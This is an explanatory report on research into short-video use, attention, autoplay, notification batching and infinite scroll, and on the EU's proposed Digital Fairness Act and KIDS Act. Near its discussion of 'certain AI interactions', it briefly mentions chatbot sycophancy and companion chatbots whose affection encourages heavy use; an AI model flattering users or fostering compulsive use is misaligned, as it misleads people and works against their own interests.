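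The most cited summary of these comparisons is *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It reviewed 71 studies of short-form video with 98,299 participants. That sample size has been prominent in public discussion, but only 14 of the studies contributed to the findings on cognition.

Across those 14 studies, people who were more engaged with short videos had poorer cognition, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation was −0.38 for attention and −0.41 for inhibitory control, the ability to resist an impulse. Across 61 studies of mental health, it was −0.21. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. At −0.38, engagement with short videos and attention share about 14% of their variation, whatever the cause.

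The result depends heavily on how researchers measured viewing. *Study* (Brown, 2025), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports correlations with cognition of −0.20 for time spent watching, −0.37 for scores on addiction scales and −0.55 for emotional attachment to the apps. Brown argues that minutes watched should matter more if watching caused the damage, and that people with poor self-control may simply be more likely to scroll compulsively. Brown also notes that all 14 studies took place in China.

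The argument is persuasive, but people are bad at estimating how long they spend on an app, and random errors in their estimates push a correlation towards zero. The correlations with addiction scales may instead be too high. Most of the 14 studies relied on people's own ratings of their attention and self-control, according to a Silicon Canals article on the meta-analysis. Someone who reports on an addiction scale that they struggle to stop watching will probably also report poor self-control, so part of the correlation may come from asking two versions of the same question.

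Nguyen and colleagues cite a study that shows why it is risky to infer a cause from a correlation. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that people who watched more short videos had poorer sustained attention, but in their longer experiment, watching short videos produced no significant change. We would expect this if people with poorer attention choose to watch more short videos, or if some other factor affects both, though one null result does not rule out harm, especially if it takes years to develop.

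About half of the studies in the meta-analysis adjusted for possible confounders, most often only age and gender. Roughly one in ten accounted for other social media use. There is therefore little reason to blame short videos in particular, since their heaviest viewers may also use their phones more for other things.

Publication bias can distort a meta-analysis even when each study in it is sound. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a striking correlation than a null result, so the average of the published studies comes out too large. According to the news aggregator AIToolly, Nguyen and colleagues checked for this bias in two ways. Egger's regression tests whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and trim-and-fill estimates what the average would be if missing studies were added. Neither method is sensitive with only 14 studies, so a reassuring result would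 not rule out publication bias.

Castelo and colleagues registered the phone trial's main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the favourable ones afterwards. Readers still can't tell from the registration whether other teams ran similar trials, found no effect and never published them.

A newer review, *Taming the endless scroll* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026), also found the evidence to be weak. Of the 42 studies it covered of people aged 25 or under, 88% measured viewing and outcomes at a single point in time, and none used logs from phones or apps. Definitions of excessive viewing ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. The reviewers rated the certainty of 12 studies as low and the other 30 as very low.

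One of the few studies in that review to use a physical measure recorded the brain activity of 29 Austrian students while they watched for a rare shape on a screen. The 14 who said they watched short videos for more than four hours a day showed a weaker brain response, of a type researchers associate with attention, than the 15 lighter viewers. Because the groups were so small, larger studies are needed to test the result.

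### Following children over time

Researchers can learn more about what causes what by measuring the same people repeatedly. Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025) describes a study in which researchers followed 8,324 American children for four years from the age of 9 or 10. The children reported how much time they spent on social media, video games, and television and videos. Their parents rated their attention and their hyperactive or impulsive behaviour.

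Children who spent more time on social media gradually became more inattentive, according to their parents. Television, videos and games showed no such link, and hyperactivity did not increase. The link with social media remained after the researchers accounted for family background and genetic risk of ADHD.

To test for reverse causation, the researchers checked whether children who were already inattentive went on to use social media more, and found that they did not. Two of the researchers, Torkel Klingberg and Samson Nivins, said in PsyPost that the link ran only from social media to inattention.

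This is stronger evidence than a one-time survey, and the absence of a link with games or television helps to rule out some confounders. If lax parental supervision explained the link with social media, for example, gaming should have shown a similar pattern. But the study is observational. A child who starts sleeping badly or falls out with friends at 12 may both turn to social media and become less attentive, and adjusting for genes and family income does not rule this out. Parents may also rate children as inattentive because they see them looking at their phones. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) therefore went too far in reporting that the data indicated a causal effect.

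Other longitudinal studies have found influence in both directions. Psychiatric News reports on a separate analysis of 11,286 adolescents from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, the large American project that also supplied the Karolinska group's data. In mid-adolescence, problematic social media use, meaning use that adolescents felt unable to control, predicted more ADHD symptoms a year later, but at some ages ADHD symptoms also predicted more problematic use. *Algorithmic short-video music consumption and academic related functions*, which surveyed university students three times, also found significant associations in both directions.

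The two analyses of American children may both be correct, since hours of use and loss of control are different things. An inattentive child might find it harder to put the phone down but spend no more total time on it. In that case, a rule that targeted only hours would miss part of the problem.

The effect in the Karolinska study was small for any one child, but the researchers argue that it could still matter across a population, because a slight shift in the average can push many more children past the threshold for a diagnosis. Average social media use rose from about 30 minutes a day at age 9 to two and a half hours at 13. Klingberg suspects the effect comes from messages and notifications, and even from wondering whether a message has arrived. If so, changing how a feed ranks videos would do little to help. The study did not measure the effects of these features separately, and its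 definition of social media included Messenger as well as TikTok.

### The 47-second attention span

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Brown quotes, has written of "the global destruction of the human ability to pay attention". In public debate, such claims often rest on simpler figures. The one cited most often comes from Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, who has studied office workers for two decades.

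In her book *Attention Span* (2023), Mark describes how her team followed people at work in the early 2000s and timed them with stopwatches. The workers spent an average of about two and a half minutes on a screen before switching to another. In later studies, researchers used software that logged computer activity. The average was 75 seconds by around 2012 and about 47 seconds in more recent studies.

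These figures measure how often people switch screens. A writer who leaves a report to check a number in a spreadsheet and then returns has switched twice, perhaps without losing concentration. Someone who daydreams in front of one document for ten minutes appears to have a long attention span. The average can also fall because people now use more programs and browser tabs for work, or because software records brief switches that an observer with a stopwatch would miss.

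The claim that human attention spans have shrunk to eight seconds, shorter than a goldfish's, has an even weaker basis. It spread through a 2015 report by Microsoft Canada, which credited a website called Statistic Brain. When the BBC journalist Simon Maybin looked for the underlying research in 2017, he could not find any.

To find out whether people's ability to concentrate has declined, researchers need to give the same test to comparable people over many years. Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2024) pooled results from the d2 test, in which people race to mark certain letters among similar ones. Adults' concentration scores rose moderately between 1990 and 2021, while children became faster but made more errors. These results do not support claims of a general collapse in concentration, though a brief test under exam conditions may miss trouble with longer tasks.

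Frequent switching could still be harmful, particularly when an app prompts it. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Smartphone checking during school hours linked to impaired cognitive control* (2026) describes a study that automatically recorded teenagers' phone use during the school day. Those who frequently checked their phones had weaker inhibitory control. This is a correlation, though, and weaker control may instead lead teenagers to check their phones more.

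### First experiments with AI assistants

Experiments on AI assistants have begun to measure whether people persist with a difficult task, which is close to sustained attention. heise online's *Study* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 354 people to solve 12 fraction problems with or without help from OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers then took the assistant away and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers counted skipping as a lack of persistence.

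People who had used the assistant solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more. In a second experiment, assistant users solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone, according to the newsletter theslowai. A third experiment found a similar effect in reading comprehension.

People can skip a problem without having lost concentration. Those who had worked alone had just practised fractions more, and those who lost the assistant may have found the remaining problems tedious by comparison. The researchers tested people minutes after taking the assistant away, so the results do not show whether a lasting ability had weakened.

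The 61% of users who mostly asked the assistant for answers did worse afterwards, while those who asked for hints or explanations showed no disadvantage. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for hints may have been more persistent to begin with. To find out whether the type of help made the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints.

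## Removing autoplay and cutting notifications: the field experiments

A law against autoplay or frequent notifications needs evidence about those specific features, which the two-week phone trial could not provide. Other researchers have changed one feature and left the rest of the product alone. Most of these experiments are small and last only days or weeks.

### Netflix without autoplay

When a Netflix episode reaches its closing credits, a "Next Episode" button appears. By default, autoplay starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. If autoplay is off, the next episode starts only when the viewer presses the button.

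In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), Schaffner and colleagues measured how turning off autoplay affected viewing among 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned half of the participants to switch it off in their account settings, which changes it on every device, and half to leave it on. A browser extension checked the setting. After 10 to 17 days, participants used their legal right to request their personal data from Netflix and gave the researchers their viewing history, including the six months before the experiment. The results did not depend on participants' memory of how much they had watched.

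Viewings less than ten minutes apart counted as one session. Before the experiment, sessions averaged 56 minutes and daily viewing averaged about 50 minutes. The table shows the effect of switching autoplay off, compared with the control group and adjusted for each group's earlier viewing habits.

| Measure | Effect of switching autoplay off |
|---|---|
| Session length | −17.6 minutes |
| Viewing per day | −21 minutes |
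| Pause between videos in a session | +24 seconds |
| Time between sessions | No significant change |

The result for sessions is easier to interpret. Sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and became shorter in the group without autoplay. Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix more often. It rose less without autoplay, and the 21 minutes is the difference between the two increases, not a drop from 50 minutes a day to 29.

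The longer pause fits the usual explanation of how autoplay works. The end of an episode is a natural point to decide whether to watch another, and autoplay removes it by starting the next episode unless the viewer acts. With autoplay off, viewers have to act to keep watching. One participant began to notice how many episodes had gone by, because each one now meant picking up the remote.

It is unclear how much of the lost viewing was unwanted. Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. Some used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep. Its logs include episodes that play while the viewer sleeps, so part of the reduction may be video that nobody was watching. But 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on.

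Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience. About a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided. Allcott and colleagues suggested testing whether a feature is addictive by whether people would choose in advance to do without it. By that test, autoplay was addictive for perhaps a third of these viewers and a convenience for half. The viewers chose without knowing how much autoplay had affected their viewing.

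With only 38 people in each group, the true effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller. It may also differ on other products. TV series made up 86% of the participants' viewing time, and a series usually has a next episode ready. On TikTok, a video starts by itself, but the user has usually just swiped to reach it.

### Delivering notifications in batches

Even an ignored notification can distract people, because they wonder what they have missed, according to research cited in *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026).

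In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues tested whether changing when notifications arrive would help users. In 2017 they recruited smartphone owners in India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The analysis covers 237 people with an average age of 30, fewer than one in five of them women. After a week of normal use, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups for two weeks. Depending on the group, an app delivered notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm) or not at all. Participants could still open any app to look for messages, and each evening they answered questions about their day.

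The table compares each group with the people who received notifications as usual. Differences are in units of standard deviations, and a plus sign means more of the problem.

| Self-reported outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing out | +0.43 | +0.32 | +0.60 |

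People who received their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and less stressed. They also unlocked their phones about 37 times a day, compared with 57 for people who received notifications as usual. Hourly delivery made little difference.

Participants who received no notifications felt less interrupted, but they did not concentrate any better and were more anxious. Fitz and colleagues suggest that worrying about missed messages used up the attention freed by fewer interruptions. The app also did not let participants change the setting. In an earlier experiment, people who silenced their own phones and could reverse the decision did report better attention. The anxiety may therefore have come partly from losing control over the setting.

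All of these results except the unlocks are self-reported, and participants knew how their notifications were arriving. The researchers compared 28 outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some differences may be due to chance. A daily question about feeling distracted showed no effect. Batching also did not change how often people felt they had used their phones more than they wanted, so fewer interruptions may do little to reduce unwanted use.

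### Why a short product test can favour a worse design

Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had substantially reduced the number of notifications it sent with no decline in engagement. Its engineers had previously chosen notifications by how likely people were to click on them. They switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make, because people may click on a notification when they were about to open Instagram anyway.

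*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. It describes a test, lasting more than a year, in which Facebook showed some users only the notifications it considered relevant. At first these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they were spending more. The findings come from Facebook's own analysts, and the paper reports the direction of the changes but not their size.

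One likely reason is that the benefits of extra notifications appear sooner than the drawbacks. A notification can bring someone back within minutes, but people may take months to learn to ignore notifications or decide to switch them off. Most product tests last two weeks or less, according to a review of 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite.

The workshop participants put rough numbers on a similar delay. When a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the rest of the effect builds up at the same rate, the share visible after t days is:

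share of final effect = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

After a week, this comes to about 15%, and after two weeks about 28%. Suppose extra notifications immediately raise daily use by 1%, but people gradually tune them out, which eventually lowers use by 2%. If tuning out follows the same curve, a one-week test would show a gain of 0.7%. The gain would disappear after a month, and after a year use would be 1% lower. A company that relied on the one-week test would launch a change that annoyed its users and eventually reduced its traffic. Sigerson and colleagues note that developers may face a similar problem when testing changes to a chatbot.

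Such reversals are rare, however. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that 95% would have led to the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality or relevance of what people see. In another Facebook test, users whose feeds no longer demoted clickbait were more active after a month but less active after two years. Longer tests seem unlikely to persuade companies to give up autoplay, which offers viewers something they chose to watch.

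Longer tests of engagement, even year-long ones, also don't measure what users want. Facebook's filtering of notifications presumably meant fewer interruptions, but it led users to spend more time on the site, some of which they may have regretted.

### Infinite scroll and added friction

Researchers have also tried to interrupt infinite scroll by restoring a stopping point or by adding friction, a small obstacle that makes people pause.

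Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, gave 30 students a made-up social media app with 30 posts. Half could scroll freely. The others had to react to each post, or press "not interested", before they could see the next one. Afterwards, the students had to say which posts they had seen. The study measured their memory on the d-prime scale, which was also used in the phone trial. Those who had to react scored 2.89, and those who scrolled freely scored 1.20.

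Students who had to react also took much longer, at 8.7 minutes compared with 3.3, or about 17 seconds per post instead of 7. The extra time could explain much of the difference in memory. In a feed with a fixed number of posts, friction increased the time people spent. The study did not test whether they would have left an endless feed sooner. Eight of the 15 students who had to react found it frustrating, and only three wanted more apps to work this way.

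In *Am I in Control?* (2026), Monge Roffarello and De Luca modified the web version of TikTok for 20 people, who used their own accounts in a laboratory. Each person tried four versions in varying order: the normal feed, one that stopped after a set number of videos until the user chose to load more, one where each video needed a tap to play, and one with both changes. On a questionnaire about feeling in control, the average score was 4.56 for the normal feed and 5.25 when people had to tap to play. It was 4.75 when they had to load more videos, which was not a statistically significant difference from the normal feed.

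But participants preferred the "load more" version. One explained that people open TikTok to let themselves be carried along, and that tapping on every video would spoil this. The researchers ended each session after 4 to 12 minutes, so the study could not show whether either change helped people stop.

In a larger TikTok study of 48 people, by contrast, Alin and colleagues found that disabling autoplay and making scrolling harder reduced compulsive use. The changes also made the app less pleasant, and either had little effect on people's sense of control or reduced it. Regulators may therefore need different designs depending on whether they want people to scroll less or to feel in control.

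### Break prompts and usage reminders

TikTok and Instagram already offer pop-ups that suggest taking a break. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar pop-up with two gentler designs in a seven-day study of 104 people in the United States and Britain. When someone had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes without a break, an app randomly chose one of three prompts. The first was a pop-up the user could dismiss. The second covered the screen with dark spots over three and a half minutes, and the third made the phone vibrate more and more strongly over the same period.

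| Prompt | Median time until the person stopped scrolling |
|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds |
| Increasing vibration | 28 seconds |
| Dark spots | 56 seconds |

The pop-up worked fastest, but people who kept scrolling after the first few seconds soon rated it as less effective. Ratings of the dark spots fell less. The type of prompt made little difference for people with low impulsivity, while highly impulsive people rated the pop-up as most effective.

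These times may make the prompts look more effective than they are. Every session over 15 minutes triggered a prompt, so the study does not show how soon people would have stopped without one. Participants also earned about $0.60 for each questionnaire they completed, and a questionnaire appeared only once they stopped scrolling, so some may have stopped to earn the money.

People often returned later, with a median gap of 3.4 hours before the next session long enough to trigger a prompt. The app did not record shorter sessions, so people may have started scrolling again much sooner. A week is also too short to show whether people learn to dismiss the pop-up automatically.

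Reminders of total phone use appear to work only while they continue. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), participants averaged 41.4 hours on their phones in a normal week and 39.0 hours, 6% less, in a week when they received notifications of how much they had used their apps. The following week, without the reminders, the average rose to 42.4 hours. The payment experiment by Allcott and colleagues had a more lasting effect, but it also cut use by much more.

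### Defaults and optional tools

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to either a product with a feature off by default or one with an optional off switch. The indirect evidence favours changing the default. Netflix has let people disable autoplay since 2020, but only through account settings on its website, and many users don't know they can. Most participants in the Netflix experiment said they disliked autoplay, but they had left it on. Similarly, few people in the digital addiction experiment used time limits until the researchers guided them through the setup.

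Turning autoplay off by default would still have a smaller effect than the experiment, because some people would turn it back on. If half did so, the share of participants who said they planned to, and if autoplay affected everyone equally, the average reduction in session length would be about 9 minutes instead of 17.6. In practice, fewer people might turn it back on. One participant wanted autoplay back simply because "I like putting things back like they were", and would probably also leave it off if that were the default. This is relevant to Article 17 of the European Union's proposed Digital Fairness Act, which concerns an off switch for addictive features.

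Tools also seem to work better when they change the feed itself. According to *A Necessary Evil* (2026), earlier research on Twitter found that people felt more in control when they could filter their feed or see that they had reached the end of the new posts. Usage dashboards and prompts to close the app did not have this effect. Meinhardt and colleagues cite another experiment in which disabling features such as infinite scroll reduced distraction by 21%.

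People may not want the same design every time they open an app. Ruiz and colleagues describe research in which YouTube users could switch between the normal version and one without distracting recommendations. Being able to switch made them more satisfied and helped them use YouTube in line with their goals. Someone looking for a repair tutorial can hide the recommendations and bring them back in the evening, which would be impossible if such recommendations were permanently banned.

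## The European Union's proposed off switch for addictive features

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling. The requirement would cover services for adults as well as children, but the features would stay on by default. Few people change such settings, so critics doubt that an off switch would achieve much.

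The European Parliament had asked for more in December 2023, when it called for a digital "right not to be disturbed". This would have kept attention-seeking features off until the user turned them on, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health law centre at Harvard.

According to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, an article from the European Policy Centre think tank, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that no new law was needed because existing EU law already addresses these harms. This is partly true, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, prohibits manipulative interfaces. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this prohibition applies only to platforms and excludes practices that fall under consumer law. The new law would also cover other businesses, including streaming services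 such as Netflix.

### What Article 17 covers

Article 17 defines addictive features as those that a company designs to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that it could reasonably foresee would do so. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists the examples as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions". A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets to zero if they miss a day.

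The words "reasonably foresee" matter because intent is hard to prove. Most large companies test a feature before launch, and a test that showed longer sessions would be evidence that the company could foresee more use. Showing that the extra use was excessive would require a baseline. A regulator could set it at a number of hours, or at the point where use disrupts sleep or work. To identify unwanted use, the baseline would have to be the amount people would have chosen in advance, which takes an experiment like Allcott and colleagues' to measure.

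The same feature can also help one person and trap another. A streak in a language-learning app may help someone keep to a study plan, while a streak in a messaging app may bring them back only because they dread losing it. Batching notifications raises a similar problem. In the experiment by Fitz and colleagues, people felt more attentive when their notifications arrived in three batches a day. Yet a Miami Herald column about the draft law cites internal Meta research in which grouping notifications about likes and comments increased engagement compared with sending them individually. Batching may protect people's attention if notifications arrive at fixed times, but it may exploit their attention if the company chooses when to send them.

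The reference to AI interactions could extend the proposal to chatbots. An off switch suits behaviour that a developer can separate from the rest of the product, such as unprompted messages or cliffhangers at the end of an answer. It suits sycophancy much less well, because flattery can affect any answer and the developer has no single component to disable. The developer would have to offer a second model or a mode with different instructions. In a companion chatbot, the affection that users want may also be what encourages heavy use.

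The Commission could update Article 17 through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself. These take effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). It would let the Commission respond to a new kind of feature without waiting years for a new law, but companies would be less certain what the article might eventually cover.

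### The rules around the off switch

Consumer law protects people's economic decisions, which makes it harder to apply to free services. Article 3(3) addresses this by treating continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", the legal term for a choice such as whether to buy something. Sibony and colleagues note that this puts into the text of the law an interpretation that had already emerged under the existing directive on unfair commercial practices.

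The directive, whose substance the new law would keep, has a two-part test for whether a practice distorts consumers' behaviour. The practice must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and it must lead them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. If autoplay starts a fourth episode and the viewer keeps watching, that would count as a transactional decision even though the viewer has paid nothing extra. The regulator would still have to show that autoplay impaired the viewer's ability to make an informed decision, which more viewing alone does not prove.

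The off switch would be simpler to enforce because Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the new digital rules unfair in itself. A regulator would have to show that a feature met the definition in Article 17 and that users could not turn it off, but not that the feature had caused anyone to make a worse decision. The think tank CFG's proposal on cognitive integrity would lower the burden of proof in much the same way.

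Two other articles could stop companies from making the switch useless:

- Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It comes with a blacklist of ten practices, which Domínguez de Olazábal says includes fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An app that asked every evening whether to turn autoplay back on could fall under this last item.
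- Article 29 bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company might break it by burying the switch several menus deep, or by resetting everyone's choice with each update.

The overlap between these rules also creates a risk that a company could argue that offering an off switch makes a feature lawful, even if the feature is manipulative. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to settle this question, because some addictive features could be unlawful under Article 10 whether or not users can turn them off.

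In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep a lower maximum fine, which must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with €50 billion in worldwide turnover, €5 billion of it in those countries, the Commission's maximum would be €3 billion, while the national maximum could be as low as €200 million.

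The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the main reason for replacing the directive with a regulation, which takes effect without each country passing its own version. The Commission's new powers also depend on an enforcement reform that Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, describes as separate. If Parliament and the Council adopted the off switch but rejected that reform, enforcement would remain mainly national.

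### On or off by default

In its impact assessment, a study of the likely costs and benefits, the Commission considered a stronger rule that would require companies to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this rule partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups. EDRi had already called for fairness by design and by default in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026). The DSA Observatory, an academic project on platform regulation, went further in a policy brief (2026) and urged the EU to blacklist some addictive practices. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation was more satisfied and called the law a "much-needed tool", according to TechCentral.ie's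 *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026).

By a rough calculation, turning autoplay off by default could shorten viewing sessions much more than offering an off switch. Turning off autoplay cut Netflix sessions by 17.6 minutes. Among Meta's users, 0.72% hid "like" counts when they had to change the setting, and 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. If people treated autoplay the same way, an off switch would shorten the average session by about 8 seconds, and an off-by-default rule by about 6 minutes.

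The real gap could be smaller. Autoplay may bother people more than like counts do, and publicity around a new law would tell them that the switch exists. Those who use it may also be the people whose viewing would fall most. But even if every user of the switch cut an hour from each session, a take-up of 0.72% would shorten the average session by only 26 seconds. An off switch can still matter a great deal to the few who use it, which is a reason to have one, but it would do little to reduce unwanted use across the population.

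The Commission's concern about consumers' experience has some support. More of the Netflix participants planned to turn autoplay back on than to keep it off, so leaving it on suits more people. But the wrong default is worse for viewers who don't want autoplay. They may lose a quarter of an hour in an evening without noticing why, while viewers who like it only have to press a button after each episode or change the setting once. This favours turning autoplay off by default. The case is less clear for uninterrupted scrolling, because a feed that stops every few posts interrupts people far more often than the end of an episode does.

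The worry about business models is harder to assess. If making a feature opt-in would cost a company a lot of revenue, many users must be leaving it off. Some of them would be people who never wanted it, and others would be people who liked it but didn't get round to turning it on. The Commission could not tell these groups apart from lost revenue alone, so it would need to know what users prefer when they have to choose and neither option is preselected.

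Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's public consultation as evidence of such a preference. Among respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted these features to be opt-in. The share among all respondents must be lower unless opponents of action also favoured opt-in. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules. If the same share supported action on addictive design, the 58% would amount to about 42% of all respondents. Respondents also chose to take part, so they probably care more about the subject than most people. The result shows that opt-in has substantial support among people who want regulation, but it can't establish what most Europeans want.

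The impact assessment also estimates that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of losses to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Much of the package concerns other matters, such as subscriptions and influencer marketing, so the figure gives little guidance on defaults. Any estimate of lost time also depends on which hours count as lost.

### The comparison with cookie banners

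Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of what happened with cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. EU law requires websites to obtain consent before using cookies for tracking. Many companies made the consent requests difficult to navigate, and the resulting annoyance became an argument for weakening privacy law. If companies make the off switches for addictive features confusing, users' annoyance could similarly become an argument for weakening the rules that require them.

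The comparison with cookie banners works better as a warning about bad design than as an argument for turning features off by default. The banners exist because tracking is supposed to be off until the visitor agrees, so websites that earn money from tracking keep asking. Under Article 17, autoplay would be on by default, and companies would have no reason to ask about it. The more likely problem is that few people would find the switch, as with Netflix's.

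An off-by-default rule would recreate the incentive behind cookie banners, since every service that profits from autoplay would want new users to turn it on. The blacklist would restrain companies from pestering people to reverse a decision, but it is uncertain whether leaving a setting untouched counts as a decision. Legislators could let a company ask once, with equally prominent answers, and forbid it to ask again. They could also require apps to obey a single setting on the phone, so that people would not have to repeat the choice in each app.

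In a part of EDRi's objection that doesn't depend on cookies, Domínguez de Olazábal asks why the EU is so reluctant to ban certain addictive features outright when it can ban some manipulative designs. One answer is that many viewers want autoplay, whereas a fake notification has no honest use. That justifies keeping autoplay available, but not turning it on by default.

### The objection that addictive design has no clinical basis

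The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank with a Brussels office, rejects the whole category of addictive features. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover any engaging medium, from books to television.

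Grady is right that social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis, and the word "addictive" suggests a medical finding that the experiments on autoplay and scrolling do not support. However, Article 17 would require a company to provide an off switch, and consumer law does not normally require evidence of illness before giving people a choice. It covers subscriptions that are hard to cancel, for example, although they cause no disorder. The relevant question is whether a feature makes people use a product more than they want to. An experiment shows that autoplay lengthens sessions, and there is weaker evidence that some of the extra viewing is unwanted. None of the experiments described so far tested streaks on their own.

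The complaint about books and television is stronger. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and broadcasters have always run one programme straight after another. If "excessive" means "a lot", the definition covers both. The remedy narrows the rule somewhat, because a company can switch off only what it can separate from the content. Netflix can stop the next episode from starting automatically and still offer every episode, but a publisher can't remove the cliffhangers from a thriller without changing the book.

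Even so, companies would have to guess where regulators will draw the line, and Grady predicts arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement. Allcott and colleagues suggest testing whether people choosing in advance would do without a feature, which would be more precise than the word "excessive". Users would disagree about autoplay, as the Netflix participants did, so legislators would also have to decide what share of users must prefer to do without a feature for the rule to apply. Testing every feature would be expensive, but the largest platforms already run experiments of this kind on their users.

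### Bans for under-18s

The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would ban infinite scroll, reward mechanics, night-time notifications and feeds based on tracking outright for under-18s. It would also set a one-hour time limit and impose duties on chatbot providers. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these two bills are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal duties.

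The bans for children would change more than the interface. An adult who switches off uninterrupted scrolling could still get a feed ranked by predicted engagement, but with stopping points. Without tracking, a platform would have less information for predicting what will hold a particular teenager's attention. The ban on night-time notifications would also address interruption, which none of Article 17's four examples directly covers.

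Bans are easier to defend for children because the charge of paternalism is weaker, but the evidence about specific features is no stronger. The Netflix and notification experiments involved adults, so they cannot show how much a 13-year-old's viewing or concentration would change. A ban also blocks useful uses of a feature. If the final text treats streaks as reward mechanics, a 16-year-old who relies on a streak to practise the piano would lose it.

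To apply the bans, companies have to know who is under 18, which may mean checking the ages of adults too. The Digital Fairness Act leaves these checks to the KIDS Act. An off switch for everyone would not require age checks. The age limit would also create an abrupt change, because a company could turn on infinite scroll on a user's eighteenth birthday and leave it on until the user objected. The change would be less abrupt if adults had to turn such features on themselves.

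Article 14 of the Digital Fairness Act takes a milder approach for children. It would require games aimed at minors to disable virtual currencies by default until a parent approves them. The Commission therefore accepts that defaults can protect people, but disagrees with EDRi about whether adults should have the same protection from addictive features.

### Where the two bills stand

Both bills were still proposals at the start of December 2026. Parliament and the Council have to agree on the final text of each, and in mid-November neither had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act. The Digital Services Act took about 22 months from proposal to adoption. At that pace, the EU would adopt the Digital Fairness Act in autumn 2028, and companies would have to comply from late 2029, because its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls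 12 months short for a law that requires so many businesses to redesign their interfaces.

Parliament and the Council can each reopen the question of defaults during the negotiations. Since 2023, Parliament has passed three resolutions calling for action on addictive design or related practices. Its original "right not to be disturbed" was closer to EDRi's position than to the Commission's. The Council has been less specific. In February 2026 it recognised a "need to address existing regulatory gaps", which could support either an off switch or a stricter rule.

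## Ranking by what users say they want: experiments on X and Facebook

The EU's proposed off switch would let adults stop a feed from scrolling endlessly, but the company could still choose every post by predicted engagement. A limit on the ranking objective would change how the company chooses posts. Whether that would help users depends on how far their clicks differ from what they want on reflection, and on whether platforms can find a better signal than clicks.

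### When a longer session is a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips, or may want the host to move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl. Similarly, a click may come from impulse or from considered judgement, and the platform records the same click either way.

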